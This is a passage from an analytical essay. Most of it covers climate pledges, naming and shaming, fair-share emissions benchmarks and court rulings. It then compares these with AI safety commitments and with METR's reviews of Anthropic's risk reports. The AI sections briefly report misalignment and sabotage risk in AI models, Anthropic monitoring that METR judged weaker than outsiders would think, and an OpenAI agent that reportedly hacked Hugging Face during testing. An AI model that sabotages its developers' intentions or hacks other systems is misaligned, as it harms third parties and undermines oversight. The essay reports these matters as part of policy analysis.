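Because the researchers assign the rules at random, these experiments can show that a rule changes how people behave, which the comparison of Kyoto with Paris cannot do. Experiments can also expose a weakness in a design. If players learn to avoid a fine by making easy pledges after a few minutes' practice, government lawyers will probably learn to do the same.

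The size of an effect is much harder to carry over from a game to governments. In the Singapore game, the student players took about seven seconds to choose their production and earned an average of 10.70 Singapore dollars. A government decides over months, through ministries and legislatures. To contribute more, it may have to persuade its coal industry, and its leaders may lose office if fuel prices rise.

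Some features of the games make cooperation easier than it is in reality. Players saw exactly what everyone had contributed, whereas countries submit pledges in different forms and dispute how to compare them. The groups were also small, and free riding generally gets worse as groups grow, so the results are harder to apply to climate than to an AI agreement among a few leading countries.

However, review might influence governments more than it influenced students. Most players never learned who the others were, and many changed partners after every round. But diplomats meet the same people for years, and their countries also have reputations to protect in trade and security.

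The Model United Nations delegates had more context, and most of their pledges were very close to the real ones, which shows that they took their roles seriously, but they had also read about the real positions. Their negotiations over a global carbon price are weaker evidence, because no government has had to hold any and the students had no real example to follow.

### Foreign criticism and public opinion

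Supporters of Paris expect review to work partly through voters, who are absent from all these games. Tingley and Tomz examined this with surveys of American adults in *The Effects of Naming and Shaming on Public Support for Compliance*. In their main experiment, 2,884 people read about a future in which the United States had joined the Paris Agreement and pledged to cut emissions by 25 per cent. The researchers randomly varied what the government did next and whether many foreign countries said the United States should be ashamed of itself.

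| What the government did | Approval without foreign criticism | Approval with foreign criticism |
|---|---|---|
| Passed no new laws | 17% | 16% |
| Cut emissions by 5 per cent | 64% | 42% |
| Cut emissions by 25 per cent, as pledged | 73% | 70% |

Criticism mattered when the government had done something but not enough. Few people approved of doing nothing, with or without criticism. Without criticism, a government that kept its whole pledge was only 9 points more popular than one that delivered a fifth of it. If other countries criticised only the shortfall, the difference grew to about 30 points, which is a substantial political incentive to keep the pledge.

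In the last row, the government had kept its pledge, but foreign countries criticised it for doing too little. Approval barely moved overall, though it fell by nine points among Democrats. Foreign criticism may therefore do more to make governments keep their pledges than to make them pledge more. Tingley and Tomz did not vary the size of the pledge, but their results suggest that a government worried about criticism could protect itself by promising 5 per cent and delivering it.

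A government can also avoid some of the loss of approval by responding to the criticism. When it apologised and promised to do better, the loss of approval for a 5 per cent cut shrank from 22 points to 8. When it told foreigners not to meddle, the loss was 16 points. Tingley and Tomz found no general nationalist backlash in the United States, which is what opponents of shaming worry about. Criticism of the 5 per cent cut reduced approval even among Republicans, and it made little difference whether the critics were American allies. New Security Beat discusses the risk of backlash in connection with foreign criticism of Brazil over fires in the Amazon.

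Criticism may be less useful for persuading countries to join a treaty. In *Catching flies with vinegar or honey*, a survey experiment on a hypothetical ban on explosive weapons, praise from other countries raised support for joining, but shaming did not. Joining can itself change opinion. *International Commitments and Domestic Opinion* (Tingley 2019) reports earlier American survey experiments in which support for emissions controls was much higher when the country was described as having joined the Paris Agreement, even though commitments under it were voluntary.

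Every respondent in these surveys had to read about the foreign criticism, but many real voters would miss the news or hear it alongside other stories. Respondents also judged a single policy, whereas voters judge a government on everything it does. The 22-point loss is therefore better read as an estimate of what criticism could do under favourable conditions than as a forecast.

### Which countries respond to criticism

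Dannenberg later worked with Marcel Lumkowsky, Emily Carlton and David Victor to survey more than 800 diplomats and scientists who had registered for the UN climate conferences, according to UC San Diego's *Naming and Shaming Can be Effective to Get Countries to Act*. Of these, 77 per cent approved of using the Paris reports to compare countries' efforts, and 57 per cent expected naming and shaming to have a substantial effect on their own country's climate policy.

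The respondents who expected most from criticism tended to come from democracies with good institutions, strong public concern about climate change and ambitious pledges, particularly in Europe. The researchers concluded that criticism would probably work less well in the United States, and least well in countries without strong democratic institutions, including large emitters such as China. On this evidence, criticism is better at keeping committed countries to their pledges than at persuading reluctant ones to act. Victor and his colleagues still think this is valuable, since even committed governments can fall short. They suggest that outside scrutiny may help explain why European governments kept to their climate goals when Russian gas supplies fell.

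These experts know far more about governments than students do, but they were reporting what they expected, and people who have spent years in the climate talks may overrate the talks' influence. They also wanted scientists and neutral bodies such as the UN to name and shame countries, but these organisations depend on countries' cooperation and seldom single any of them out. Carlton thinks campaigners and journalists do it more effectively.

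According to *Strategic objectives underpin national climate pledges*, campaigners also shame democracies more often than other countries, and monitoring groups concentrate on large emitters. Democracies may respond by making pledges they are sure they can keep, which would repeat the pattern in the Singapore game.

Dannenberg and her co-authors also asked about linking trade measures to climate performance, which could influence countries that ignore criticism. Support was again strongest among respondents from rich countries with good institutions, especially in Europe. Respondents elsewhere considered such measures less legitimate, less effective and more likely to damage cooperation.

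## Whether fairness formulas shaped how pledges were judged

Governments have never agreed on how to calculate the size of each country's Paris pledge, so researchers and campaigners calculate fair-share benchmarks themselves, using formulas much like the ones negotiators set aside before Kyoto. Journalists and campaigners use these benchmarks to rate pledges, and courts have begun to refer to them, but very few governments seem to have used them to choose a target.

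### Countries must explain why a pledge is fair, but nobody grades the answer

At first, countries could choose whether to explain why their pledges were fair. The UNFCCC's *Lima Call for Climate Action* of December 2014 said only that the information countries provided "may include, as appropriate" why a pledge was "fair and ambitious", and governments defined neither word. Their 2018 rulebook made the explanation compulsory but still let each country decide what to include.

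Under the Paris Agreement, each pledge is expected to reflect the country's highest possible ambition, and the global stocktake is expected to assess progress "in the light of equity". But the agreement has no mechanism for reviewing whether a single country's contribution is adequate, as Rajamani, Jeffery and colleagues (2021) point out in *National ‘fair shares’ in reducing greenhouse gas emissions within the principled framework*.

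The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) doesn't judge individual pledges because that is outside its mandate, according to *Estimates of fair share carbon budgets for the Netherlands* (Pelz, Robiou du Pont and Nicholls, 2025). It does accept that a country's contribution can be assessed only in relation to a fair share, and it has categorized the methods of calculating fair shares.

### How outsiders calculate a fair share

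The most direct way to judge pledges is to divide a path for world emissions that meets the Paris goals among countries under several principles, then compare each pledge with the results. In *Equitable mitigation to achieve the Paris Agreement goals* (2017), Yann Robiou du Pont and colleagues did this with five approaches to fairness. China's pledge was weaker than all five required. India's was in line with two and the European Union's with three. Whether the EU's pledge is fair therefore depends on which approach the reader chooses.

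Climate Action Tracker, a project run by climate research groups, gives each country a single rating. In the first years after the Paris Agreement, it combined published estimates of a country's fair emissions into a range and rated the country's pledge by where it fell, from "highly insufficient" to "role model". The project acknowledges in *Comparability of effort* that there is "no single, agreed framework" for a fair contribution. But a short rating is easy to put in a headline, and both governments and journalists use the ratings widely.

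The campaign groups behind the Civil Society Equity Review use a third method, the Climate Equity Reference framework, which divides up the work of cutting emissions instead of the right to emit. As Greenhouse Development Rights' *Zero Carbon, Zero Poverty* explains, users of an online calculator choose how to count responsibility, capacity to pay and the need for development. The calculator combines these settings with figures on population, GDP and carbon intensity to produce each country's share of the global effort. A rich country's share can exceed what it could cut at home, and it is then expected to pay for the remaining cuts abroad. Climate Action Network (2022), an international coalition of environmental groups, wants to use fair shares to campaign for much more of this funding.

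### The Netherlands under four formulas

In their study of the Netherlands, Pelz and colleagues show how much a benchmark depends on the principle and the start date. Greenpeace commissioned the study for a lawsuit against the Dutch state and asked for the most lenient settings that the EU's scientific advisers had considered, so that a country that failed under them would also fail under stricter ones.

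The simplest of the four formulas gives every person in the world an equal share of the carbon dioxide that people could still emit at the start date. It then subtracts what the country has emitted since:

budget left = population share × (global budget left + world emissions since the start date) − national emissions since the start date

Another version gives a country a smaller share the higher its GDP per person. The researchers applied both versions from 2015, the year of the Paris Agreement, and from 1990. They assumed that from the start of 2023 the world could emit another 250 billion tonnes and still have an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C.

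| How the formula divides the budget | Start date | Dutch budget left in 2023 (billion tonnes of CO₂) | Year it ran out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equally per person | 2015 | −0.07 | 2022 |
| Equally per person | 1990 | −2.23 | 2008 |
| Less for richer countries | 2015 | −0.73 | 2017 |
| Less for richer countries | 1990 | −4.42 | 1996 |

The Netherlands has recently emitted about 0.15 billion tonnes a year, so it has exceeded its budget by between six months' and almost thirty years' worth of emissions. The start date matters so much because the Dutch have long emitted more per person than the world average. Counting from 1990 raises their equal share to about 3.3 billion tonnes, but they emitted 5.5 billion from then to the end of 2022.

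The result also depends on the estimate of the global budget. Using the IPCC's older figure and subtracting only the emissions since then would have left the Netherlands 0.23 billion tonnes under equal shares from 2015, enough for about a year and a half. The other three budgets would still have been overspent.

The study leaves out grandfathering, which divides a budget in proportion to current emissions. The global budget equaled nearly seven years of world emissions, so grandfathering would have given every country nearly seven years at its current level. For the Netherlands, that is about 1 billion tonnes. Whether the country has any of its budget left therefore depends on whether grandfathering counts as fair.

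### Where the benchmarks agree

Li, Pelz and colleagues (2025), in *A principle-based framework to determine countries’ fair warming contributions*, made similar calculations for 195 countries and included other greenhouse gases, such as methane. They started from an equal share of allowable warming per person. In some versions, they then raised or lowered each country's share by up to half according to its ability to pay or how much it had earned from fossil fuels. Finally, they subtracted the warming each country had already caused.

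The start year, 1850 or 1990, affected the results more than anything else tested. Measuring ability to pay by the interest rate on government bonds instead of GDP per person gave China, India and Indonesia smaller budgets, because lenders consider these countries fairly safe. It gave Russia, Iran and Brazil larger ones.

Even so, under every approach, 84 to 90 countries, including all the major developed ones, had used up their shares for 1.5 °C by 2021. In the main calculation, India still had 77 per cent of its budget. The choice of approach therefore changes how far most rich countries are over their limit, but not whether they are over it. The result is less stable for countries in between, such as China, which used up its budget only in 2021 and would have some left if the goal were 2 °C.

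Better climate science will not settle most of these disagreements soon. Dekker, Hof and colleagues (2025), in *Navigating the black box of fair national emissions targets*, measured how much of the variation in fair shares comes from each assumption. Ethical choices have a large effect in the short run, including on the pledges governments are making now. The temperature goal and assumptions about gases other than carbon dioxide matter more later. They also estimated that between 0.5 and 7.4 trillion dollars would have to flow between countries in 2030 to make up for unfair targets.

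### The objection that no benchmark is neutral

Dooley, Holz and colleagues (2021), in *Ethical choices behind quantifications of fair contributions under the Paris Agreement*, argue that combining the many possible answers doesn't make the result impartial. Someone has to decide which methods to include and how to combine them, and these decisions favour some countries over others. They reviewed sixteen studies and found that ten presented their results as neutral.

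Climate Action Tracker is one of Dooley and colleagues' main examples. Its older method removed statistical outliers before forming a country's range. Suppose four studies put a rich country's fair emissions at 10, 70, 80 and 90 million tonnes, and only the first gives much weight to the needs of poor countries. Removing the 10 makes the experts seem to agree on 70 to 90, but it also removes an ethical position. Dooley and colleagues add that some principles cannot sensibly be averaged. Guaranteeing poor people a decent minimum, for example, conflicts directly with grandfathering, which protects those who already emit most.

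They reject grandfathering as a principle of fairness, though they acknowledge that some people defend it on practical grounds. Grandfathering can be hard to spot because many benchmarks start at a country's present emissions and move gradually towards a fair level, which gives heavy emitters extra allowances along the way. Kartha, Athanasiou and colleagues (2018) had already criticised the 2017 study that used five approaches for methods that favoured high emitters.

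*Effect of discontinuous fair-share emissions allocations immediately based on equity* (Robiou du Pont, Dekker and colleagues, 2025) shows that benchmarks starting from present emissions reward past inaction, and do so more each time researchers update them. For example, two similar countries might each emit 100 million tonnes in 2015. By 2025, one has cut its emissions to 80 million tonnes and the other still emits 100 million. If a new benchmark draws a straight line from each country's current level to 40 million tonnes in 2035, it allows the country that made no cuts to emit 100 million tonnes more than the other over the decade.

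The proposed solution is to apply the fairness principle at once, so that a heavy emitter's allowance drops straight to its fair level. No country could cut its emissions that abruptly, so most of the difference would become a duty to pay for cuts elsewhere. This removes the reward for delay but makes the benchmark less useful as a target for domestic policy.

Dooley and colleagues recommend that researchers state their ethical assumptions openly and leave the decision to politics. This is good advice, but it would leave governments with several openly argued benchmarks and no agreed way to choose among them. Dooley and colleagues are also involved in the dispute themselves, since three of them wrote one of the six studies they praise for being explicit.

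### Using law to narrow the range

Rajamani and colleagues look for a test that depends less on the researcher's own ethics, so they ask which methods are consistent with principles governments have already accepted in environmental law, such as common but differentiated responsibilities. They reject grandfathering and methods that put the cuts where they are cheapest. This rules out the Triptych, the sector-by-sector method that the EU used before Kyoto, because it assigns larger cuts to countries with many cheap ways to cut emissions.

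They combined the results of the remaining methods into a range for each country. If every country emitted the most its range allowed, world emissions in 2030 would be 63 billion tonnes, about twice the 31.9 billion available for keeping warming well below 2 °C. They therefore moved every country the same proportion of the way down from the top of its range until total emissions met the temperature goal. That proportion was 56 per cent for well below 2 °C and 72 per cent for 1.5 °C. For example, a country with a range of 40 to 90 million tonnes would be allowed 62 million under the looser goal and 54 million under the stricter one.

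The results are demanding. The United States and Japan would have to cut their emissions to about zero by 2030, while Germany, France and Britain would have to remove more than they emitted or pay for equivalent cuts abroad. Among the G20 countries, only India could emit more than it does today.

The legal test accounts for little of these results. It lowered the lenient end of the range for the United States and Japan by only a few per cent. Most of the tightening comes from moving every country down its range, which Rajamani and colleagues justify by the duty to prevent harm and the temperature goal. Moving each country by the same proportion was their own choice. It requires a country with a wide range to give up more tonnes than one with a narrow range, so a country's duty oddly depends partly on how much researchers disagree about its share. Legal principles can exclude some formulas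 but are too general to determine a single one.

### What governments write about fairness

Winkler, Höhne and colleagues (2017), in *Countries start to explain how their climate contributions are fair*, read 163 of the first Paris pledges to see how countries defended them. In 75, countries claimed to be fair without a detailed explanation, and in 86 they relied on their own analysis. Only Nigeria and South Africa referred to analysis by outsiders. Bolivia's own calculations were the most extensive, dividing a global carbon budget according to several indicators. No country considered what would happen if all the others used its approach.

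The most common argument countries made for their emissions targets was that they produced only a small share of world emissions. Of the 101 countries that made this argument, 96 each produced less than 1 per cent, but all 101 together produced almost a quarter. If they all did little for this reason, the combined effect would be substantial.

Rajamani and colleagues extended the count to 168 pledges submitted by the end of 2020, including 41 revised ones, and checked each argument against their legal principles.

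| Reason given for calling the pledge fair | Number of pledges | Do the legal principles support it? |
|---|---|---|
| Small share of world emissions | 111 | Only for the least developed countries and small island states |
| Emissions per person | 73 | Yes |
| Being a least developed country or small island state | 61 | Yes |
| Progress beyond the country's own earlier effort | 55 | No |
| Historical responsibility | 37 | Yes |
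| GDP per person | 27 | Yes |
| Consistency with the country's own targets | 26 | No |
| Emissions per unit of GDP | 24 | No |
| Least-cost path | 8 | No |

The most common argument was still that a country's share of global emissions was small, and 52 of the countries using it were neither among the least developed nor small islands. The 26 countries that called their pledges fair because the pledges matched their own targets used circular reasoning. Emissions per unit of GDP, which Norway had wanted to weight most heavily before Kyoto, also fails the legal test because it measures an economy's efficiency more than what its people owe.

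References to historical responsibility rose from 21 in the first count to 37 in the second, so the compulsory explanation may have encouraged countries to engage a little more with principles. But countries can mention a principle without using it to calculate a target, and in the first round only nine translated an indicator into a level of emissions or action. Pelz (2025) gives governments a practical guide to doing this in later pledges, from choosing principles and indicators to presenting the results.

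### Do countries choose the principles that suit them?

In *Warming assessment of the bottom-up Paris Agreement emissions pledges*, Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen found that the pledges for 2030 added up to about what they would if every country had picked the most lenient of five ways of sharing a path well below 2 °C. If countries kept pledging this way, the world might warm by 2.3 °C by 2100.

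This match doesn't prove that governments searched for the most convenient principle. A government that set its pledge based on what its industries and voters would tolerate could reach a similar number without considering fairness. The 75 unsupported claims fit this explanation quite well, since officials may often settle the number first and write the fairness section afterwards.

The arguments countries chose to make are more direct evidence, but that evidence is mixed. If countries argued from self-interest, those with low emissions per person would cite their figure and those with high emissions would avoid it. But Winkler and colleagues found that many low emitters never used the argument, while countries emitting as much as 25 tonnes per person did. Some of these high emitters pointed out that their figure was falling, which is also self-serving. Self-interest is a weaker explanation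 for the many low emitters that didn't mention theirs.

Li and colleagues expect similar behaviour in debates over long-term targets. Countries that industrialised early may prefer a late start date, while Switzerland and Finland could point out that they never extracted much fossil fuel. India may stress its large population. These are predictions about what would suit each country, and Li and colleagues didn't test them against what governments argued.

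Robiou du Pont and Meinshausen suggest letting each country use the fairness principle that suits it best, but apply it to a stricter temperature goal than the real one. If every country aimed for 1.3 °C in its own calculation, their combined emissions would keep warming well below 2 °C, and aiming for 1.1 °C would keep it to 1.5 °C. However, governments would have to agree to use a temperature goal that the world has already passed, purely to offset one another's bias.

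### Whether any target came from a benchmark

The EU's planning for 2040 is the best-documented case of official advisers using fair shares. In 2023 the European Scientific Advisory Board on Climate Change, an independent body set up under EU law, separately estimated how much the EU could fairly emit between 2020 and 2050 and how fast the EU could realistically cut its emissions at home.

The estimates of a fair share and of what was feasible did not overlap. The fair shares ranged from minus 85 billion tonnes to 40 billion, while the fastest feasible path, a 95 per cent cut by 2040, would still produce 52 billion. The board recommended a cut of 90 to 95 per cent by 2040, with further help for cuts outside the EU to make up the difference.

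In this advice, feasibility set the range of possible targets, and the fair-share estimates were a reason to aim for the top of that range and to pay for emissions cuts elsewhere. The European Commission then recommended 90 per cent, the bottom of the range. A fair-share benchmark may have helped to rule out a lower target, but nobody derived the target from it.

Robiou du Pont's biography in the Dutch study says that the British government used his studies to set its net-zero target and 2030 pledge, and that the government of the Australian state of Victoria, among others, has also used them to set targets. He is describing his own influence, and a government can consult a benchmark without following it. Dooley and colleagues cite national studies of Ireland, Britain and Sweden in which fair-share targets were about twice as ambitious as existing policy.

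No large rich country has promised what the stricter benchmarks require for 2030. The Netherlands, for example, aims to cut its emissions to 55 per cent below their 1990 level by then. If fair-share formulas affected such targets, it was by strengthening the case for somewhat larger cuts.

### Courts have used benchmarks more often than they have enforced them

Unlike the stocktake, national courts can examine one country's target and ask the government to defend it. They have treated benchmarks in quite different ways, and only the first ruling in the table below ordered a government to reach a specific figure.

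| Ruling | Use of a benchmark | What the court required |
|---|---|---|
| Urgenda, Netherlands, 2015–2019 | Took a figure from an IPCC range for industrialised countries | A cut of at least 25 per cent by 2020 |
| Neubauer, Germany, 2021 | Used a national carbon budget from expert advisers as a guide | A law setting out cuts after 2030 |
| KlimaSeniorinnen, European Court of Human Rights, 2024 | Criticised Switzerland for having no carbon budget or equivalent limit | Better climate rules, with no figure |
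| International Court of Justice, 2025 | None for individual countries | Nothing directly, as the opinion was advisory |
| Bonaire, Netherlands, 2026 | Asked why Dutch emissions per person should exceed the global average budget | New targets in law, with no figure |

In the first case, the Urgenda foundation sued the Dutch state for doing too little about climate change. In 2015 a court in The Hague ordered the state to cut the country's emissions by at least 25 per cent from 1990 levels by 2020, and the Supreme Court upheld the order in 2019. The figure was the bottom of the 25 to 40 per cent range that the IPCC had published in 2007 for industrialised countries as a group. The judges applied the group's minimum to the Netherlands, without calculating a Dutch share, because the state hadn't given a convincing reason for doing less.

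The order was binding from 2015, but the government made little effort to carry it out, according to Verfassungsblog's *The Bonaire Climate Case* (2026). The Netherlands eventually complied, with considerable help from low gas prices and the pandemic. Compliance with even an enforceable target can be weak evidence that the target had influence if events outside the government's control caused much of the result.

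Urgenda also weakened the argument that governments use most often in their pledges, which is that their share of emissions is small. The Dutch state had said that its emissions were too small to matter, and the Supreme Court rejected this. The German Constitutional Court agreed with the Dutch court, and Canada's Supreme Court quoted with approval an Australian judge who had rejected the same argument about a coal mine. Countries can still make the argument in their pledges, but it is now a poor defence in several courts.

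### From ordering a number to demanding an explanation

In the German case, young people challenged a climate law that had no detailed plan for the years after 2030. The judges drew on a carbon budget from the government's environmental advisers, who had given Germany a share of the global budget based on its population. They considered the figure too uncertain to enforce exactly, but used it to show that the law would leave very little of the budget for after 2030. They ordered parliament to specify the later cuts. Parliament went further and, within months, raised the 2030 target from 55 to 65 per cent below 1990 levels. This is probably the strongest evidence that a benchmark changed a target, although no court ordered the new number.

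The European Court of Human Rights followed a similar approach in April 2024, in a case brought by the KlimaSeniorinnen, a group of older Swiss women. It held that Switzerland had violated their right to private and family life, partly because it had not quantified how much it could still emit. The court ruled that states have little freedom over whether to pursue adequate emissions goals, but more over how to reach them. Verfassungsblog notes that the judgment offers little guidance on how to tell whether a specific target is high enough. For that, the court referred to each state's duties under national and international law.

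In a July 2025 advisory opinion, the International Court of Justice concluded that countries don't have unlimited freedom over their Paris pledges. They must exercise due diligence, so that each pledge reflects the country's highest possible ambition and all the pledges together can meet the 1.5 °C goal. The court expects more of countries with greater responsibility and means. Under this reading, critics have stronger grounds to challenge a pledge than if each country were the only judge of its own ambition, but the court didn't say how large any country's share should be.

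### Bonaire: a fair-share claim without a fair-share order

The lawsuit for which Greenpeace commissioned the Dutch budgets was one of the first national cases to apply both the Strasbourg judgment and the advisory opinion. Greenpeace and eight residents of Bonaire, a Caribbean island that belongs to the Netherlands, filed the claim, according to Jones Day's *Hague District Court Rules the State of the Netherlands Must Adopt Absolute* (2026). Greenpeace asked the court to order net-zero emissions by 2030, counting cuts that the Netherlands paid for abroad, and net zero within the country by 2040. It also asked for a national carbon budget and an explanation of why that budget was fair.

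On 28 January 2026, the district court in The Hague found the existing Dutch targets insufficient. It objected that the government started from past emissions, a form of grandfathering, and had not clearly quantified what the country could still emit. It also faulted the state for not explaining why Dutch emissions per person should be well above the global average budget per person. Researchers had made all these criticisms of pledges for years, and the criticisms helped decide this case.

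But the court did not adopt a fair-share figure. It ordered the state to write economy-wide emissions targets into law, with interim targets up to 2050, "without prescribing specific figures" (Clifford Chance, *Dutch lower court finds Netherlands climate policy breaches the human rights*, 2026). The state has 18 months to change its rules, and the order applies even if there is an appeal.

Verfassungsblog suggests two reasons for this restraint. Since Urgenda, many Dutch politicians have accused judges of making policy, some have tried to restrict lawsuits by interest groups, and the government has been slow to obey other environmental orders. A specific number is also legally risky. In a Dutch case against the oil company Shell, a claim for a 45 per cent cut failed on appeal largely because it was uncertain which percentage should apply.

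Parts of the Bonaire reasoning may be weak. The judges treated a UN conference statement that the world needs to cut emissions by 43 per cent by 2030 as a binding standard for industrialised countries. A Verfassungsblog post questions whether this has a clear legal basis, since governments had only "recognized" the need for the cut.

The order also leaves the hardest question to the state, which must choose a principle of fairness and a method of applying it with only limited guidance on either. If Greenpeace thinks the new targets are too weak, it can go back to court, and the judges may have to decide whether the state's choices were adequate. They could not impose a figure in those proceedings, because the district court dismissed Greenpeace's request for one.

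## What pledges and caps on AI have achieved so far

No government has pledged a limit on frontier AI or accepted one in a treaty, so the evidence on each design comes mostly from companies' promises and one American export rule. Companies have published their own limits and later loosened some of them. Outside reviewers have gained much deeper access to one company, Anthropic, though it can still remove evidence from their reports. The United States dropped the export rule two days before companies had to comply. The shared limit on AI capabilities that OpenAI proposed in November 2026 is still only a proposal.

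### The Seoul commitments

The nearest AI equivalent of the Paris pledges is the Frontier AI Safety Commitments, which sixteen companies signed in May 2024 at a summit hosted by Britain and South Korea. Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Seoul Summit* lists signatories including Amazon, Google and OpenAI from the United States, Mistral AI from France, G42 from the United Arab Emirates, Samsung from South Korea and Zhipu from China. Others signed later, including the chipmaker Nvidia, and Longterm Wiki puts the total at 20.

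Each company promised to publish a safety framework, a document explaining how it would measure severe risks from its models and what level of risk it would refuse to accept. The companies also promised not to develop or deploy a model if they could not reduce its risks enough, as Total Telecom's *UK puts AI safety in the spotlight at the AI Seoul Summit* reported. Like pledges under the Paris Agreement, the frameworks had a deadline, the AI summit in Paris in February 2025, but each company decided for itself what counted as too dangerous.

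At the Seoul summit, 27 countries and the European Union set a goal of developing common risk thresholds before the Paris summit, according to the law firm Freshfields. China was not among them. The Paris summit ended without any such thresholds, and the United States and Britain declined to sign its declaration.

In December 2025 METR, an American non-profit that evaluates AI models, counted twelve companies with a published framework, all of them among the 20 signatories. That is 60 per cent of signatories, close to the share of parties to the Paris Agreement that had submitted a 2035 emissions target a year after the deadline. Mistral and the three Chinese signatories were not on METR's list. Elon Musk's company xAI had only a draft ready for the AI summit in Paris. It promised a final version within three months, missed that deadline too, and published it in August 2025.

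At the first AI summit, held at Bletchley Park in 2023, four leading developers agreed to let government testers examine their models before release. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments* (2024) cites a Politico report that three of the four had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute the agreed access by late April 2024. Companies may have done better on the later Seoul promise because publishing a document is easier than giving testers access to models.

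### Companies have moved their own limits

OpenAI revised its framework in April 2025. The new version lets the company relax its requirements if a competitor releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first announce the change publicly and judge that it does not meaningfully increase the overall risk. This is the opposite of the "I will if you will" approach to carbon prices, because OpenAI reserved the right to do less if others did less.

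In February 2026, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, replaced its 2023 promise to stop training more capable models if its safety measures were not ready for them. The new commitment is weaker and depends partly on what competitors do. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, said it made little sense for the company to bind itself alone while others raced ahead.

Both companies' reasoning matches the standard explanation of why countries hold back on climate action. A company that stops alone loses customers and researchers, and the danger remains if a rival trains the same model a few months later. The argument is reasonable, but it was just as valid in 2024, when any signatory could have made it. The companies had signed a promise that they had little reason to keep once it put them at a disadvantage.

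The Seoul commitments also have no clear equivalent of the Paris expectation that each new pledge will go beyond the last. Anthropic changed its thresholds for AI that automates AI research and for AI that helps create new biological and chemical weapons between its February and August 2026 risk reports, according to the contents list of its *Risk Report* (2026). A company can change a threshold to make it more precise as well as to weaken it, but a change makes successive reports harder to compare, much as UNEP's new benchmark did for the emissions gap.

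Self-set thresholds have had some effect. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it had paused parts of the development of its model Astra after tests showed large advances in coding and cybersecurity. X-Risk Daily's *X-Risk Weekly* (2026) reports that the model had crossed a threshold the company calls "critical". Eleven days later, OpenAI said it would slow its work more generally. X-Risk Daily reported the following week that one of OpenAI's AI agents had hacked another AI company, Hugging Face, during testing in July, which surprised OpenAI's officials. The first pause is the best evidence that a framework changed what a company did. The wider slowdown followed a public embarrassment and might have happened without any framework.

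Independent trackers have rated the companies poorly. The Future of Life Institute, a campaign group that favours much stricter limits, graded seven AI companies in summer 2025. Anthropic got the highest overall grade, a C+, and no company scored above a D for its plans to keep control of AI as capable as humans. In August 2025, 60 British parliamentarians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing its Gemini 2.5 Pro model weeks before it published details of the safety tests. Google replied that it was honouring its public commitments. The Seoul commitments were worded loosely enough for both sides to maintain their position.

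California has since turned part of the system into law. An act of September 2025 requires the largest developers to publish and follow a safety framework, with fines of up to a million dollars per violation. Each company still writes its own framework, so the law backs a self-set pledge with a penalty. In the Singapore experiment by Del Ponte and colleagues, such fines made players keep their pledges but did not make them do more. It is too early to tell whether companies will respond the same way, for example by writing vaguer frameworks.

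### The Hiroshima reports

In October 2023 the G7, a group of seven rich democracies, issued a code of conduct for developers of advanced AI as part of its Hiroshima Process. The code recommends eleven actions, such as testing models before release and protecting them from theft. The OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, launched a reporting system for the code in February 2025. Companies fill in a questionnaire about how they identify risks, secure their systems and govern themselves, and the OECD publishes the answers.

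About twenty organisations had reported by the end of April 2025. They included Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, several large Japanese companies, and some firms that use AI but don't train frontier models. Meta and xAI were not among them.

The Hiroshima system's common questionnaire makes answers easier to compare than frameworks in twenty different formats, an advantage the first Paris pledges lacked. But developers use it to describe their practices, not to set limits, and the OECD neither grades the answers nor visits the companies to check them. A developer can accurately report that it tests for dangerous capabilities without saying what result would make it stop. The Hiroshima system therefore includes the reporting part of the Paris cycle, but no pledges against which to measure progress.

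### What METR could see at Anthropic

Review has been most thorough at Anthropic. In October 2025 the company published its first report on the danger that its own models might act against human intentions, *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (Bowman, Wagner and colleagues, 2025). The report, which METR reviewed, concluded that the risk of such actions contributing to a catastrophe was "very low, but not fully negligible". *Making sense of the misalignment risk model* (2026) recounts that by August 2026 Anthropic was calling the risk "low", in a 186-page report that also covered automated AI research and chemical and biological weapons.

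METR's review of the section on misalignment (AI systems pursuing aims their developers did not intend) in Anthropic's Risk Report appeared on 20 October 2026. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report and did not examine the models or the company's systems. Anthropic had the right to veto the review or redact any part of it but did neither, though METR made minor changes after the company commented on a draft.

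METR's best guess was that the risk was indeed low. It attributed this mostly to the limits of the models' abilities, and less to Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training. It called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would reveal a higher risk if there were one. Examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version suggested to METR that the company's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would think.

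METR checked whether the company's conclusion was true. This is a more searching review than countries receive under the Paris Agreement, where experts check a government only against its own pledge. METR also found that the main reason for reassurance, the models' limited ability, will disappear as models improve.

Anthropic had engaged these reviewers under older terms. On 15 October, five days before their review appeared, it announced that a METR team had begun to receive access similar to an employee's. It said the biosecurity organisation SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture were also working as evaluators (Anthropic, *An update on independent evaluators*, 2026). The METR team has six members, and Anthropic cannot veto what they publish, according to Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026).

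The first results came out on 5 November in METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research. The public learned this almost four months after the date the finding described, which is a long delay for a threshold meant to give early warning.

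Deeper access also led to less published evidence. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The company wanted to remove details that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions and a list of the important evidence it could not discuss. Outsiders could read everything METR wrote in the October review, which was based on only one document. METR had seen far more by the November review, but readers had to take much of its reasoning on trust.

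A review can also lead to corrections before the final judgment. METR reviewed the February 2026 version of an earlier Anthropic report on sabotage, then reviewed a revised version it received on 3 March (METR, 2026). In May it again published an original and an updated review, this time of the section on automated research in Anthropic's February risk report, and expected the public version to change accordingly (METR, 2026). Companies seem willing to fix an argument that a reviewer finds weak, which is much easier for them than delaying a model.

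### Is METR independent enough?

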